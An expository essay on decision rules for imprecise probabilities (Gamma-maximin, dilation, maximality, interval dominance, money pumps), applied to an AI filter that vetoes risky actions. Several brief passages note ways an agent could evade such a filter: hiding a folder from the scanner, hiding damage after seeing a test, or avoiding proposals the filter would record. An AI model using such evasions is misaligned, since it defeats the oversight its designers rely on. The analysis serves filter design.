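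Ellsberg's urn produces the same violation. Gamma-maximin ranks a bet on red, worth 1/3, above a bet on blue, worth 0 in the worst case. If both bets also pay on yellow, the ranking reverses, because the bet on blue or yellow is worth 2/3 for certain, while the bet on red or yellow may be worth only 1/3. Many people choose this way, and economists who regard these choices as reasonable count the reversal in the rule's favour.

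Giving up independence does not expose the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues prove this for options that Gamma-maximin prefers to doing nothing. If several options together lose in every state, their total has a negative expected value under any distribution in the credal set. At least one option must then have a negative expected value under that distribution, so its lower expectation is also negative, and the rule would have rejected it in favor of doing nothing.

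When the values of actions add, the worst plausible expectation of a bundle is at least as high as the sum of its actions' worst plausible expectations. A bundle of permitted actions is therefore acceptable as a whole if the filter uses each action's own break-even probability. But an acceptable bundle can also contain actions that the filter would veto individually. Compared with waiting, repairing A gains 0.6 if the fault is in A and loses 0.4 if it is in B, and the reverse is true of repairing B. If those gains and losses add, doing both repairs is worth 0.2 more than waiting wherever the fault is, yet a filter that checks the repairs one at a time vetoes both.

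### Why larger sets produce more vetoes

Adding a distribution to the credal set can lower an action's worst case but can never raise it. Against a null action of fixed value, each new theory can only turn a permission into a veto. *SAGE* gives a formula for one version of this effect. The designer starts with a calibrated forecast and lets a fraction ε of the probability lie anywhere at all. The worst-case expected loss is then:

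(1 − ε) × expected loss under the forecast + ε × largest possible loss

For the log-file deletion, with a forecast of 0.00089, the upper probability of harm is (1 − ε) × 0.00089 + ε. This passes the threshold C of 0.001, and the filter vetoes the deletion, once ε, the weight reserved for unforeseen theories, exceeds about 0.00011, or one part in nine thousand. If ε exceeds C, the filter vetoes even an action whose forecast probability of harm is zero. Few forecasters could honestly claim an ε small enough to avoid these vetoes, so a designer who wants to use this rule with a low threshold must also limit which theories enter the set, or how much harm they can predict.

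Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, defend worst-case rules against the charge of extreme pessimism. They note that the best worst-case choice is often the one a Bayesian would make using a "maximum entropy" prior, roughly the most evenly spread prior that the constraints allow. The repair example fits this pattern if the agent may flip a coin, because the coin flip is also one of the best options for someone who sets *p* at 0.5. This defense does not help a filter that has one action and a fixed null action. The filter has nothing to hedge against, and the worst distribution is the one with the highest probability of harm.

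### Dilation

Evidence can widen the range of expected values, as a larger set of distributions can. Let X be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let Y be an event, independent of the coin, whose probability *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. A bet pays 1 if X occurs. Its expected value is 0.5 under every distribution, so Gamma-maximin prefers it to a certain payoff of 0.4.

Someone now offers to reveal, for free, whether X and Y match, meaning that both occur or neither does. The probability of a match is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½, whatever *q* is. The probability that both events occur is ½*q*, so the probability of X is ½*q* ÷ ½ = *q* given a match and 1 − *q* given a mismatch. After either answer, the probability of X could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's lower expectation therefore falls from 0.5 to 0, and the agent takes the 0.4 instead.

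This is dilation, in which a probability that was precise, or nearly so, becomes less precise after every possible result of a test. An agent that foresees it expects 0.4 if it looks at the result and 0.5 if it does not, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid the free answer. The aversion to evidence in the previous section arose because the threshold was set below the break-even probability, but this aversion can arise without such a gap.

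The effect can occur with much smaller probabilities. Suppose long records show that deletions of a certain kind destroy customer data 8 times in 10,000. A filter with C = 0.001 permits them. A new scanner marks half of the folders green and half amber, and nobody knows how the colours relate to losses. If all the losses fall among green folders, the probability of loss is 0.0016 for a green folder and 0 for an amber one, but the reverse is also possible. Whichever colour the scanner shows, the probability lies between 0 and 0.0016, so the filter vetoes a deletion it would have permitted without the scan.

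The two vetoes rest on incompatible assumptions. Green folders can have a loss rate of 0.0016 only if amber folders have a rate of zero, because the average must remain 0.0008. Gamma-maximin allows this inconsistency because it selects the worst theory separately after each result.

Dilation can occur without complete ignorance about the test. One of Grünwald and Halpern's examples has only two theories. With their small number ε set to 0.1, both theories put the probability of a good outcome at 0.82. Under the first theory, a test reads 0 nine times in ten, and the outcome is good in 90 per cent of those cases but only 10 per cent of the rest. The second theory swaps the roles of the two readings. After either reading, the probability of a good outcome is 0.9 under one theory and 0.1 under the other.

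A Bayesian who started with even weights would now give nine times as much weight to the theory that had predicted the reading nine times as strongly. The updated average would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as before the reading. Conditioning each theory separately discards how well each one predicted the reading, and a worst-case rule then gives the poor predictor full influence.

### Whether refusing evidence is irrational

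Teddy Seidenfeld pressed the sequential objection in 2004 when comparing Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility. The plan that Gamma-maximin ranks highest before a test may not be the one it ranks highest afterwards, so an agent can end up refusing free evidence. Economists call this failure dynamic inconsistency or time inconsistency, with slightly different definitions. In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concluded more broadly that if the preferences in Ellsberg's urn problem lead to an aversion to information and to decisions that depend on sunk costs, those preferences were not rational in the first place.

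The danger is clearest for a naive agent, one that does not foresee its own change of mind. Suppose it can either take 0.4 now or pay a fee of 0.01 to learn the answer about X and Y and then choose between the bet and 0.4. It plans to take the bet and values that plan at 0.49, so it pays. Once it has the answer, it takes the 0.4 instead and ends up with 0.39, less than the 0.4 it could have had for certain at the start.

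Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that naive behaviour of this sort is irrational but defends the agent that foresees the change. The title refers to three properties that a theory of choice cannot fully combine: the freedom to represent any attitude to uncertain probabilities, consequentialism (a decision depends only on what can still happen), and dynamic consistency (the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start). Expected utility theory has the last two because it satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle, which the Ellsberg preferences violate. In Siniscalchi's view, critics who call the resulting behaviour embarrassing are expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency.

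Siniscalchi also disputes the description "aversion to information". When the agent looks at the answer, it learns something but also loses the ability to hold itself to its original plan. An agent that could bind itself to "bet on heads whatever the answer" would still have its 0.5 after looking, so the agent that pays to avoid looking is paying to preserve its commitment.

A variant of Ellsberg's urn separates the two effects. The urn holds thirty black balls and sixty that are red or yellow in unknown proportion, and the prize is 10. Without a test, the agent can take a bet that wins on either black or yellow, which guarantees an expected payoff of 3.33, or bet on red alone, which guarantees nothing. A free test reveals whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent can collect the prize, and otherwise the agent chooses between black and red. A plan to choose red if the ball is not yellow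 wins on red and yellow, so it guarantees an expected payoff of 6.67. But once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst-case expectation for red is zero, so the agent switches to black and the guarantee falls back to 3.33. The test would raise the guarantee by 3.33 if the agent could commit to the plan, but the lack of commitment cancels that gain.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes to guard against an urge. But they reply that a way of modelling uncertainty is not an urge, and that a person who dislikes its results can change it. Siniscalchi answers that someone who has thought the matter over and kept their preferences has nothing left to correct.

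That answer is less convincing for a filter, which has no considered preferences to respect. Its designers choose the rule and can change it if they dislike the results. They can also program the filter to keep commitments, which people often fail to do. The practical problem is that an agent seeking approval for the deletion has an incentive to keep the folder away from the scanner, and anyone who wants to obstruct a routine deletion can order a scan of unknown reliability.

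Grünwald and Halpern trace the inconsistency to planning for one game against an opponent, whom they call a bookie, and then playing another. In one game, the bookie chooses a distribution from the credal set before the test, so the agent's best strategy is the plan with the best worst case at the outset. In the other, the bookie chooses after seeing the result, so the agent does best to condition on the result and apply the worst-case rule to what remains. Each strategy is consistent within its own game.

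For a filter, this is a factual question about whether anything can respond to the test. If the scanner's colours have a fixed but undiscovered relation to losses, the bookie has already moved, and a veto whichever colour appears is a mistake in that game. But if a deceptive agent can see the colour before deciding where to hide the damage, the scan gives the opponent information too, and the filter has good reason to become more cautious.

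### What evidence is worth under the rule

Dilation makes some evidence unwelcome, but Gamma-maximin can also value evidence unusually highly. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes two quantities that analysts may confuse. The first is the ordinary value of information, which is calculated under each distribution in the credal set and so gives a range. The second is specific to a decision rule. It is the best score the rule can give a plan that uses the information, minus the best score it can give a fixed action.

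In the repair example, an agent with perfect information about the fault always repairs the right part and gets 1. Without it, an agent using a single distribution from the set expects the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the information is worth the smaller of the two, between 0.25 and 0.5. A Gamma-maximin agent without the information would wait and get 0.4, so the information is worth 0.6 to it. It would therefore give up more utility for a diagnosis than the diagnosis is worth under any distribution in the set.

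Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information under Gamma-maximin is never below the range of its values under the individual plausible distributions, but can be above it. In the paper's smallest example, each of two actions yields 1 in one state and −1 in the other, with the states reversed between them. Perfect information is worth 2 under Gamma-maximin, but at most 1 under any single distribution. The excess disappears if the agent may randomise. In the repair example, choosing by coin flip raises the value of acting without a diagnosis from 0.4 to 0.5, and the diagnosis is then worth 0.5.

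The value of perfect information under Gamma-maximin can also fall within the range of values given by the individual distributions. Iskandar applies the method to a model of treatments for the side effects of chemotherapy, with a credal set built from twelve distributions. Perfect information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient, depending on the distribution, and about £189 under Gamma-maximin.

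Another theorem in the paper shows that evidence never has negative value under Gamma-maximin if the agent can take the same action whatever the result, because it can then do at least as well as it would have done without the test. The value can be negative if the agent has to let its action vary with the result. In Iskandar's example, the agent chooses between a null action worth 0 and an action that gains 1 when the signal matches a hidden state and loses 1 when it does not. The credal set contains every mixture of a certain match and a certain mismatch. Any plan that takes the non-null action on only one of the two signals has a lower expectation of −½.

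Iskandar notes that analysts who decide whether to fund research can always choose not to act on inconclusive results, so for them the value cannot be negative. A filter that recalculates its worst case after each test can disregard such results only if its designers build in that option.

### Committing to a plan

The most direct fix is to apply Gamma-maximin once, to whole plans, and then follow the chosen plan. In the scanner example, suppose each deletion has a benefit of 1 and each loss a harm of 1,000. Permitting every deletion has an expected value of 1 − 0.0008 × 1,000 = 0.2. Permitting only the green ones halves the benefit, but all the losses may fall among them, so the lower expectation is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Vetoing everything is worth 0. The best plan is therefore to permit every deletion, whatever the scanner shows.

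In other problems, the best plan uses the evidence, though not always by conditioning on it. Grünwald and Halpern refer to a variation on the Monty Hall problem, the puzzle about switching doors in a game show, in which the best plan neither conditions on the evidence nor ignores it.

Commitment can make the filter's individual decisions harder to defend. The filter permits the deletion of a green folder although one plausible theory puts the probability of loss at 0.0016, above the threshold. An auditor who looks at that decision alone sees a breach of the rule. The defence is that amber folders are completely safe under the same theory, but this defence requires the auditor to consider what the filter would have done with a folder of a different colour.

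Planning also takes a lot of computation. Twenty tests with two possible results each can produce more than a million combinations, and a complete plan needs a verdict for every one. Iskandar notes that an exhaustive search for the best plan is feasible only when the information can take few values. A Bayesian maximiser can instead wait for the results and work out the best action for the combination that occurs. A plan also cannot cover a test that nobody foresaw, so the filter then has to use some rule for updating.

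### Rectangular credal sets

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed requiring the credal set to be rectangular. A set is rectangular with respect to a test if it contains every distribution made by combining the probabilities of the test results from one member with the conditional probabilities after each result from any member, possibly a different member for each result. Grünwald and Halpern prove that under this condition, any strategy that Gamma-maximin selects after the test is also optimal before it. If every distribution gives every result a positive probability, the converse also holds. Rectangularity is not necessary, since some sets without it also avoid a conflict between the choices made before and after the test.

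In the scanner example, a designer can make the set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. One of these has a loss rate of 0.0016 among both green and amber folders, so its overall rate is also 0.0016. The filter now vetoes the deletion both before and after the scan. This makes it consistent, but only because the set no longer fixes the overall loss rate at the recorded 0.0008, which was the most reliable fact available.

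Enlarging a set of distributions to make it rectangular can remove all the information it contained. Grünwald and Halpern consider an event with a known probability of 2/3 and an observation whose relation to the event is unknown. Before the observation, the agent predicts that the event will occur and expects to be wrong one time in three. Afterwards, it chooses its prediction by flipping a coin and expects to be wrong half the time. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one is the set of all distributions, so an agent that adopts it flips a coin even before the observation.

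A credal set that is rectangular for one test may not be rectangular for another. In Ellsberg's urn with thirty red marbles, the set is rectangular for a test that reveals whether the drawn marble is red, but not for one that reveals whether it is yellow. If an agent can choose among many tests, enlarging the set to make it rectangular for all of them can discard most of the designer's information, while enlarging it for only a few leaves the original problem in the others.

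According to Siniscalchi, this approach has nonetheless been the most popular in applications, because it lets a planner work backwards from the last decision to the first. It also suits the game in which the bookie moves after the test. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the agent has the same information in that game as it would with the enlarged set and a bookie who moves first. A filter that guards against an adversary able to react to its tests therefore loses nothing it could have relied on.

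### Keeping account of branches that did not happen

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead keep the original credal set and make the update depend on the plan. As Siniscalchi describes one of their rules, the agent first finds the distributions under which its plan was optimal and notes the plan's lowest value under any of them, given the test result. It then drops every distribution under which the plan does worse than that, and conditions the rest on that result.

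In the example of the coin and the event Y, the best plan is to bet on heads after either answer, and it is optimal among the available plans when *q* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. After a match, the bet is worth *q*, so its lowest value over that range is 0.4. Under this rule, the agent keeps every distribution with *q* of at least 0.4. The bet's lower expectation is now 0.4, which ties with the alternative, so the agent can follow its plan. After a mismatch, it would have kept the distributions with *q* of at most 0.6.

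The agent discards low values of *q* in one case and high values in the other, although neither answer is evidence for or against any value of *q*, because a match has probability ½ whatever *q* is. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to such distortions of belief and show that the agent's later decisions can depend on money it has already spent. In their example, an agent may pay 3 to add a prize of 10 if a ball is yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent bets on red if it paid and on black if it didn't, although its evidence and remaining choice are the same in both cases.

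Siniscalchi defends the consistency of this approach but shares some of the discomfort. In his own example, two agents learn that a ball is not yellow and can then bet on black or red. They differ only in the prize they would have won if the ball had been yellow. After updating, one has a single probability and the other has a range. He finds this hard to reconcile with the usual idea that imprecision reflects the quality of a person's information.

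Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI alignment, also takes account of what did not happen, but without discarding distributions in this way. It addresses agents whose environment is too complex for any of their precise hypotheses to be true. Such an agent therefore uses sets of distributions as its hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst case. After an observation, it takes the policy's expected value from that point on under each distribution and multiplies it by the probability that distribution gave the observation. It then adds the value the policy would have earned under the same distribution in the branches that did not occur, and takes the minimum of these sums. A final rescaling, the same for all distributions, does not affect the choice.

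The table applies this update to the coin after a match, for an agent whose policy is to bet on heads after a mismatch.

| Choice after a match | Value from the match branch | Value from the mismatch branch | Total | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | ½*q* | ½(1 − *q*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take 0.4 | 0.2 | ½(1 − *q*) | 0.7 − ½*q* | 0.2 |

The agent bets, as it had planned. A low *q* makes the bet look bad after a match, but it would have made the bet good after a mismatch, and the total includes both cases. The method also handles the two theories that both gave a good outcome a probability of 0.82. After a reading of 0, one theory has a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the poor predictor no longer has full influence. If the agent's policy is to bet on the good outcome after either reading, the total is 0.82 under both theories, and the agent keeps to that policy.

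A filter using such an update would have to store a weight and a constant for every distribution, and the constants depend on its own policy in cases that never arose. Suppose the policy had been to take the sure 0.4 after a mismatch. The mismatch branch would then contribute 0.2 at every value of *q*. After a match, the lowest total would be 0.2 for the bet and 0.4 for the sure payment, so the agent would take the payment. Two filters with the same theories and the same test result can therefore give opposite verdicts, each consistent with its own policy.

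## Maximality and interval dominance: rejecting only what is clearly worse

Gamma-maximin almost always selects a single option, but its choice can depend on one pessimistic theory in the credal set. Maximality and interval dominance reject an option only when some other option is better under every theory in the set, so several options often remain.

Maximality rejects an option X when some option Y on the menu is better under every distribution. For a closed credal set, that condition is:

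lower expectation of (Y − X) > 0

Interval dominance rejects X only if some Y meets a stricter condition:

lower expectation of Y > upper expectation of X

Maximality compares X and Y under one distribution at a time. Interval dominance compares Y under its worst distribution with X under its best, even when these differ and so cannot both be correct. If Y is better in that comparison, it is also better under every single distribution, so maximality rejects everything that interval dominance rejects. Troffaes proves this, and also proves that maximality never rejects an option that Gamma-maximin selects.

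### The repair example

Maximality looks at differences between options, so the intervals for single options are not enough. In the repair example, the differences are:

| Comparison | Difference in expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Repair A minus costlier route | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Repair A minus repair B | 2*p* − 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Repair A minus wait | *p* − 0.4 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| Repair B minus wait | 0.6 − *p* | −0.15 to 0.35 |
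| Repair B minus costlier route | 1.1 − 2*p* | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| Wait minus costlier route | 0.5 − *p* | −0.25 to 0.25 |

Only the first difference has the same sign at every value of *p*. Maximality therefore rejects the costlier route and keeps the other three options, including waiting, even though waiting isn't the best option under any distribution.

Interval dominance keeps all four options. The highest lower expectation is 0.4, from waiting, and no option has an upper expectation below that. The rule would reject the costlier route only if its extra cost exceeded 0.35, and even then only by comparison with waiting. Even if the engineers gathered enough evidence to narrow *p* to between 0.55 and 0.75, interval dominance would reject only waiting and repairing B. It would still keep the costlier route, because that route's range of 0.45 to 0.65 overlaps the ordinary repair's range of 0.55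 to 0.75.

Troffaes's version of both rules first removes any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This step would catch the previous case, but the two rules can still disagree about the options that remain. In his coin example, where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, one bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, while another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The first bet passes the initial step because it pays more on heads. But its expected payoff is lower than the second bet's whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, which covers the whole range, so maximality rejects it. Interval dominance keeps it because its upper expectation of 2.78 exceeds 2.35, the highest lower expectation of any option.

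Under either rule, shrinking the credal set can remove options but never restore them. A designer can therefore read a long list of surviving options as a sign of thin evidence. Gamma-maximin can restore rejected options, and it usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance, so its result would hide how thin the evidence is.

### One action against a null action of known value

A filter with the smallest menu compares only the proposed action and the null action. Suppose the null action has the same expected value *v* under every distribution, and the proposed action's expected value ranges from *l* to *u*.

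Maximality rejects the action if its expected value is below *v* under every distribution, which means *u* < *v*. Interval dominance rejects it if its upper expectation, *u*, is below the null action's lower expectation, which is *v*, so the condition is the same. E-admissibility keeps the action if at least one distribution gives it an expected value of *v* or more. Some distribution in a closed set attains *u*, so E-admissibility also rejects the action exactly when *u* < *v*. Swapping the two options shows that each rule rejects the null action exactly when *l* > *v*, so all three rules always give the same verdict.

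| Range of the action's expected value | Maximality, interval dominance, E-admissibility | Gamma-maximin | Averaging with weights from the credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely above *v* | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Contains *v* | Undecided | Veto, or a tie if *l* = *v* | Depends on the weights |
| Entirely below *v* | Veto | Veto | Veto |

The three rules leave the log-file deletion undecided because its probability of harm is between 0.0006 and 0.0020, so it could be above or below the break-even probability of 0.001.

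The choice among these three rules therefore makes no difference for a filter that compares one proposal at a time with a safe null action. How the designer handles undecided actions matters far more, and using Gamma-maximin amounts to vetoing them.

Which options a filter can veto also depends on the menu. Compared only with waiting, each of the three repairs has a range that contains 0.4, so a filter that evaluates one proposal at a time leaves all three undecided. The filter can veto the costlier route only if the menu also includes the ordinary repair of A and the rule compares the options under each distribution separately.

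### When the null action is itself risky

Maximality and interval dominance can disagree when the null action's value is also uncertain. Suppose a storm is approaching a power network, and an agent proposes to send electricity along a cheaper line. If the storm is mild, the probability of a blackout is 0.03 with the change and 0.02 without it. If the storm is severe, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.10.

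If we ignore the savings, doing nothing is safer under both theories and every mixture of them, so maximality vetoes the change. Interval dominance leaves the change undecided because the two options' ranges, 0.03 to 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.10, overlap. Most of the uncertainty is about the storm, which affects both options. Subtracting one option's figure from the other's under each theory removes this shared uncertainty, whereas comparing the ranges counts it twice.

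Suppose the change brings a benefit *b* and a blackout causes a loss *L*. The verdict depends on the ratio *b*/*L*, the largest increase in the probability of a blackout that the benefit would justify.

| Rule | Vetoes if *b*/*L* is | Undecided if *b*/*L* is | Permits if *b*/*L* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 | above 0.02 |
| Interval dominance | never | 0 to 0.10 | above 0.10 |
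| Gamma-maximin | below 0.02 | exactly 0.02 | above 0.02 |
| Averaging, even weights | below 0.015 | exactly 0.015 | above 0.015 |

The change adds at most two percentage points of risk, but interval dominance permits it only if the benefit would justify an increase of more than ten points, and can't veto it however small the benefit. In such an environment, a filter using this rule would refer nearly every proposal to whoever handles undecided cases.

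E-admissibility and maximality still agree here, as Troffaes notes they do whenever there are only two options. In that case, an option is best under no distribution exactly when it is worse than the other option under every distribution.

However, gamma-maximin no longer vetoes every case that maximality leaves undecided. In the earlier grid example, gamma-maximin permitted cutting power to one district, although maximality leaves that choice undecided because each option is safer under one of the two theories.

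### Why anyone uses interval dominance

Interval dominance needs only two numbers for each option, its lower and upper expectations. With *n* options, that makes 2*n* bounds, whereas maximality may need the lower expectation of *n*² − *n* differences. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, describe a procedure that finds the highest lower expectation and rejects every option whose upper expectation is below it. No other comparisons are necessary, because an option whose upper expectation is below any rival's lower expectation is also below the highest one. For 1,000 actions, the procedure needs about 2,000 bounds, while maximality may need 999,000 differences.

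Interval dominance therefore works well as a first screen, because every maximal option survives it. A filter can run it on the full menu and then apply maximality to what remains. If 30 of the 1,000 actions survive, the second stage has to compute at most 870 differences.

A five-action example shows why the second stage is worth running. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give the actions these ranges of expected value:

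| Action | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.45 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Interval dominance rejects only action 4, whose upper expectation is below the 5.0 that action 3 guarantees. Maximality also rejects action 5, because the payoffs underlying the table give action 2 a higher expectation than action 5, by at least 0.05, under every distribution.

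Sometimes a filter has only the bounds on each probability. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a blackout with the cheaper line between 0.03 and 0.12, and another puts it between 0.02 and 0.10 without that line. Nobody has recorded which assumptions about the storm produced which figures. The same assumptions might give 0.03 with the cheaper line and 0.10 without it, so the change might make the network safer. Interval dominance correctly leaves the change undecided here. Its weakness is that it also does so when the filter has a record of which figures belong together.

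### Switching plans at a loss

Maximality can permit a series of switches that leaves an agent with a clearly worse plan. Suppose the maintenance agent plans to repair A by the ordinary route and asks to switch to repairing B. The difference in expected value between the plans ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so maximality rejects neither, and the agent switches. It then asks to switch from repairing B to repairing A by the costlier route. That difference can also be positive or negative, so the agent switches again. Its new plan is worth 0.1 less than its original plan under every distribution. Maximality would have rejected a direct switch between these two plans. Interval dominance would have allowed it, so an agent using that rule can make the same mistake in one step.

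Maximality permits the second switch at any cost up to 0.5. If the costs are permanent, such as discarded spare parts, the agent can also repeat the cycle, because costs already incurred lower the value of both remaining options equally and don't affect the comparison. After four rounds at 0.1 each, the repair of A is worth at most 0.35, less than the 0.4 the agent could have had by waiting at the start.

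Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes arguments that agents who violate a supposed requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew the decision problem in advance. The requirement here is completeness, which says that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Maximality allows a third attitude, a preferential gap, which, unlike indifference, can persist when one option gets slightly worse. The costlier route is a worse version of repairing A, but maximality still does not rank it below repairing B.

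Gustafsson concedes that this pump, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang, does not force the agent to lose. The agent could refuse the second switch without acting against any preference, so a would-be exploiter might only exchange one item for another. His argument relies instead on a principle he calls Rational Decomposition. Under this principle, an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the fault lies in the agent's beliefs or preferences. Without this principle, he argues, no requirement would steer the agent away from the loss at any moment when it could act. If neither switch is irrational on its own, the agent's preferences become suspect.

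Włodek Rabinowicz's counterexample to the principle has the same structure as the repair example. An agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts B first, then A, then a worse version of A. The other puts A first, then its worse version, then B. Trading A for B is acceptable under the first ranking, and trading B for the worse version of A is acceptable under the second, but the two trades together lead to a loss under both. In the repair example, *p* = 0.25 produces the first ranking and *p* = 0.75 the second. Gustafsson replies that Rabinowicz's agent considers each trade without looking ahead. He adds that even if the agent looks ahead and wrongly expects to stop at B, the irrationality of the whole sequence still doesn't guide it when it chooses.

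That reply has less force against a filter, because its designers can supply the missing guidance. They must decide whether an undecided verdict allows a switch. If it does, the agent can complete both switches. If the filter instead keeps the current plan unless the new one is better under every distribution, it blocks the first switch and the pump never starts. The agent then stays with whichever plan it began with.

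### Remembering what the agent turned down

Another remedy is to let the verdict depend on past options. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose anything it considers strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. The post replies to writers on AI safety who hold that advanced agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue strategies worse than others available to them. Under Thornley's policy, the maintenance agent may switch from A to B, but may not then take the costlier route to A. The agent loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred that route over B.

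Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy would force it to act against its preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left only C, which is worse than B. But by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

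Maximality satisfies the transitivity condition, because if one option beats a second under every distribution and the second beats a third, then the first beats the third. The condition about advance knowledge is harder for a filter to meet, since proposals reach it one at a time. Suppose the agent gives up the ordinary repair of A in favour of repairing B, then finds that the part for B is out of stock and that another team has taken the tools for the ordinary repair of A. The agent can now use the costlier route, worth between 0.15 and 0.65, or scrap the machine, worth 0. Both are worse than the repair it turned down, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both, even though the costlier route is clearly better than scrapping. Thornley would blame the lost value on the agent's lack of knowledge, not its preferences. The filter still needs an exception for cases where every remaining option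 is worse than one that is no longer available.

The policy also makes verdicts depend on the agent's earlier choices. Two agents can face the same choice between repairing B and the costlier route to A, and only the one that gave up the ordinary repair has to stay with B. Critics of Gamma-maximin raised a similar complaint against updating rules that made later bets depend on money already spent. The complaint is weaker here because the agent's earlier choices don't change its probabilities and only narrow a choice that maximality had left open.

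To apply the policy, the filter has to store the value of each rejected option under every theory, because ranges alone don't show that the costlier route is worse than the ordinary one. An agent can also get round the record by never proposing the ordinary repair, which leaves the filter with nothing to store.

### Planning ahead

An agent can avoid the pump without a record of past options if it compares whole plans at the start. It has three plans: keep the ordinary repair of A, switch to B and stay there, or switch to B and then to the costlier route. Maximality rejects the third plan because it is worth 0.1 less than the first at every value of *p*. The agent must then stick to the plan it chose, because maximality would still accept either option at the second choice if that choice were considered alone.

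Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, study this mismatch in general. They call a rule subtree perfect if it gives the same solution to a later choice whether that choice is considered alone or as part of the full problem. They show that a subtree perfect rule must rank the options completely, which maximality, interval dominance and E-admissibility do not do. Gamma-maximin ranks them completely but violates another necessary condition. Maximising expected utility with a single distribution is subtree perfect if no event in the problem has probability zero.

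Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable, but point out that a fixed plan may be acceptable when the person who makes it cannot change course later, for instance because others carry it out. A filter can work this way. The practical obstacle is the number of plans, as it is for a filter that commits to a plan under Gamma-maximin.

### Solving a decision tree backwards

Backward induction is the usual way to avoid listing every plan. In an ordinary decision analysis, the analyst starts with the last decisions, keeps the best option at each, replaces the decision with that option's expected value and works back to the start. A set-valued rule may keep several options at each decision, and no single number summarises them, so the analyst keeps a set of partial plans, combines them with the earlier options and applies the rule again.

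This method is safe if it produces the same plans as applying the rule once to the complete list. In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes prove that this holds for maximality and E-admissibility, provided that every distribution gives every possible outcome a positive probability. The method fails for interval dominance and Gamma-maximin. Kikuti and colleagues (2010) classify the rules the same way and give their own example of the method failing for interval dominance.

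| Rule | Does backward induction give the same plans as the full list? | Is the rule subtree perfect? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, one distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximality | Yes | No |
| E-admissibility | Yes | No |
| Interval dominance | No | No |
| Gamma-maximin | No | No |

Maximality passes because, when two plans differ only after some event, their difference in expected value is the probability of that event multiplied by the difference between the later options. If one later option is worse under every distribution, the plan that contains it is too, so the analyst can discard that option early. As with ordinary expected utility, the argument fails if a distribution gives the event zero probability, because the plans are then equal under that distribution.

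Interval dominance fails because uncertainty about the value of the rest of the plan widens both intervals. In Huntley and Troffaes's example, an event with probability ½ leads to a choice between an option worth exactly 1 and an option worth between 2 and 3. Interval dominance rejects the option worth 1. If the event does not occur, the agent receives something worth between 1 and 3. The plan containing the rejected option is therefore worth between 1 and 2 overall, and the other plan is worth between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance would have kept both plans if it had been applied to whole plans from the start.

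This failure matters little. Huntley and Troffaes show that backward induction with interval dominance keeps every maximal plan and every E-admissible plan. It can wrongly discard a plan only if another plan beats it under every distribution. Interval dominance is therefore still a valid first screen in a sequence of decisions, with maximality applied to the remaining plans at the end.

Gamma-maximin's failure is more serious because the rule can discard the plan that is best by its own standard. Kikuti and colleagues' 2005 paper adapts an example from Seidenfeld that contains the repair problem. After a coin toss, the agent can take 0.4 for certain, an option worth *p* or an option worth 1 − *p*, where *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75. The probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.5. The agent can see the coin before choosing for a fee of 0.35, or commit beforehand for 0.4. If it commits beforehand,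 it must choose either the certain payment or one of two hedges. One hedge gives the option worth *p* after heads and the option worth 1 − *p* after tails, and the other reverses them.

The agent can build either hedge itself at the lower fee by seeing the coin and then choosing accordingly. Each home-made hedge has a lower expectation of 0.1 after the fee, compared with 0.05 for the ready-made one. But Gamma-maximin, applied backwards, selects the certain 0.4 after either result, which rules out the home-made hedges and leaves three plans tied at 0.05. Interval dominance keeps ten of the problem's twelve plans, including the overpriced ready-made hedges. Maximality removes those hedges and keeps eight plans, and E-admissibility keeps four.

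Backward induction also saves work under maximality. Huntley and Troffaes apply it to an oil prospector who can drill, walk away or first pay for a test of the site. The full method compares ten plans at once, while backward induction never compares more than three. The only plan that survives is to drill without testing, so a sequence of decisions can have a single solution even when probabilities are imprecise.

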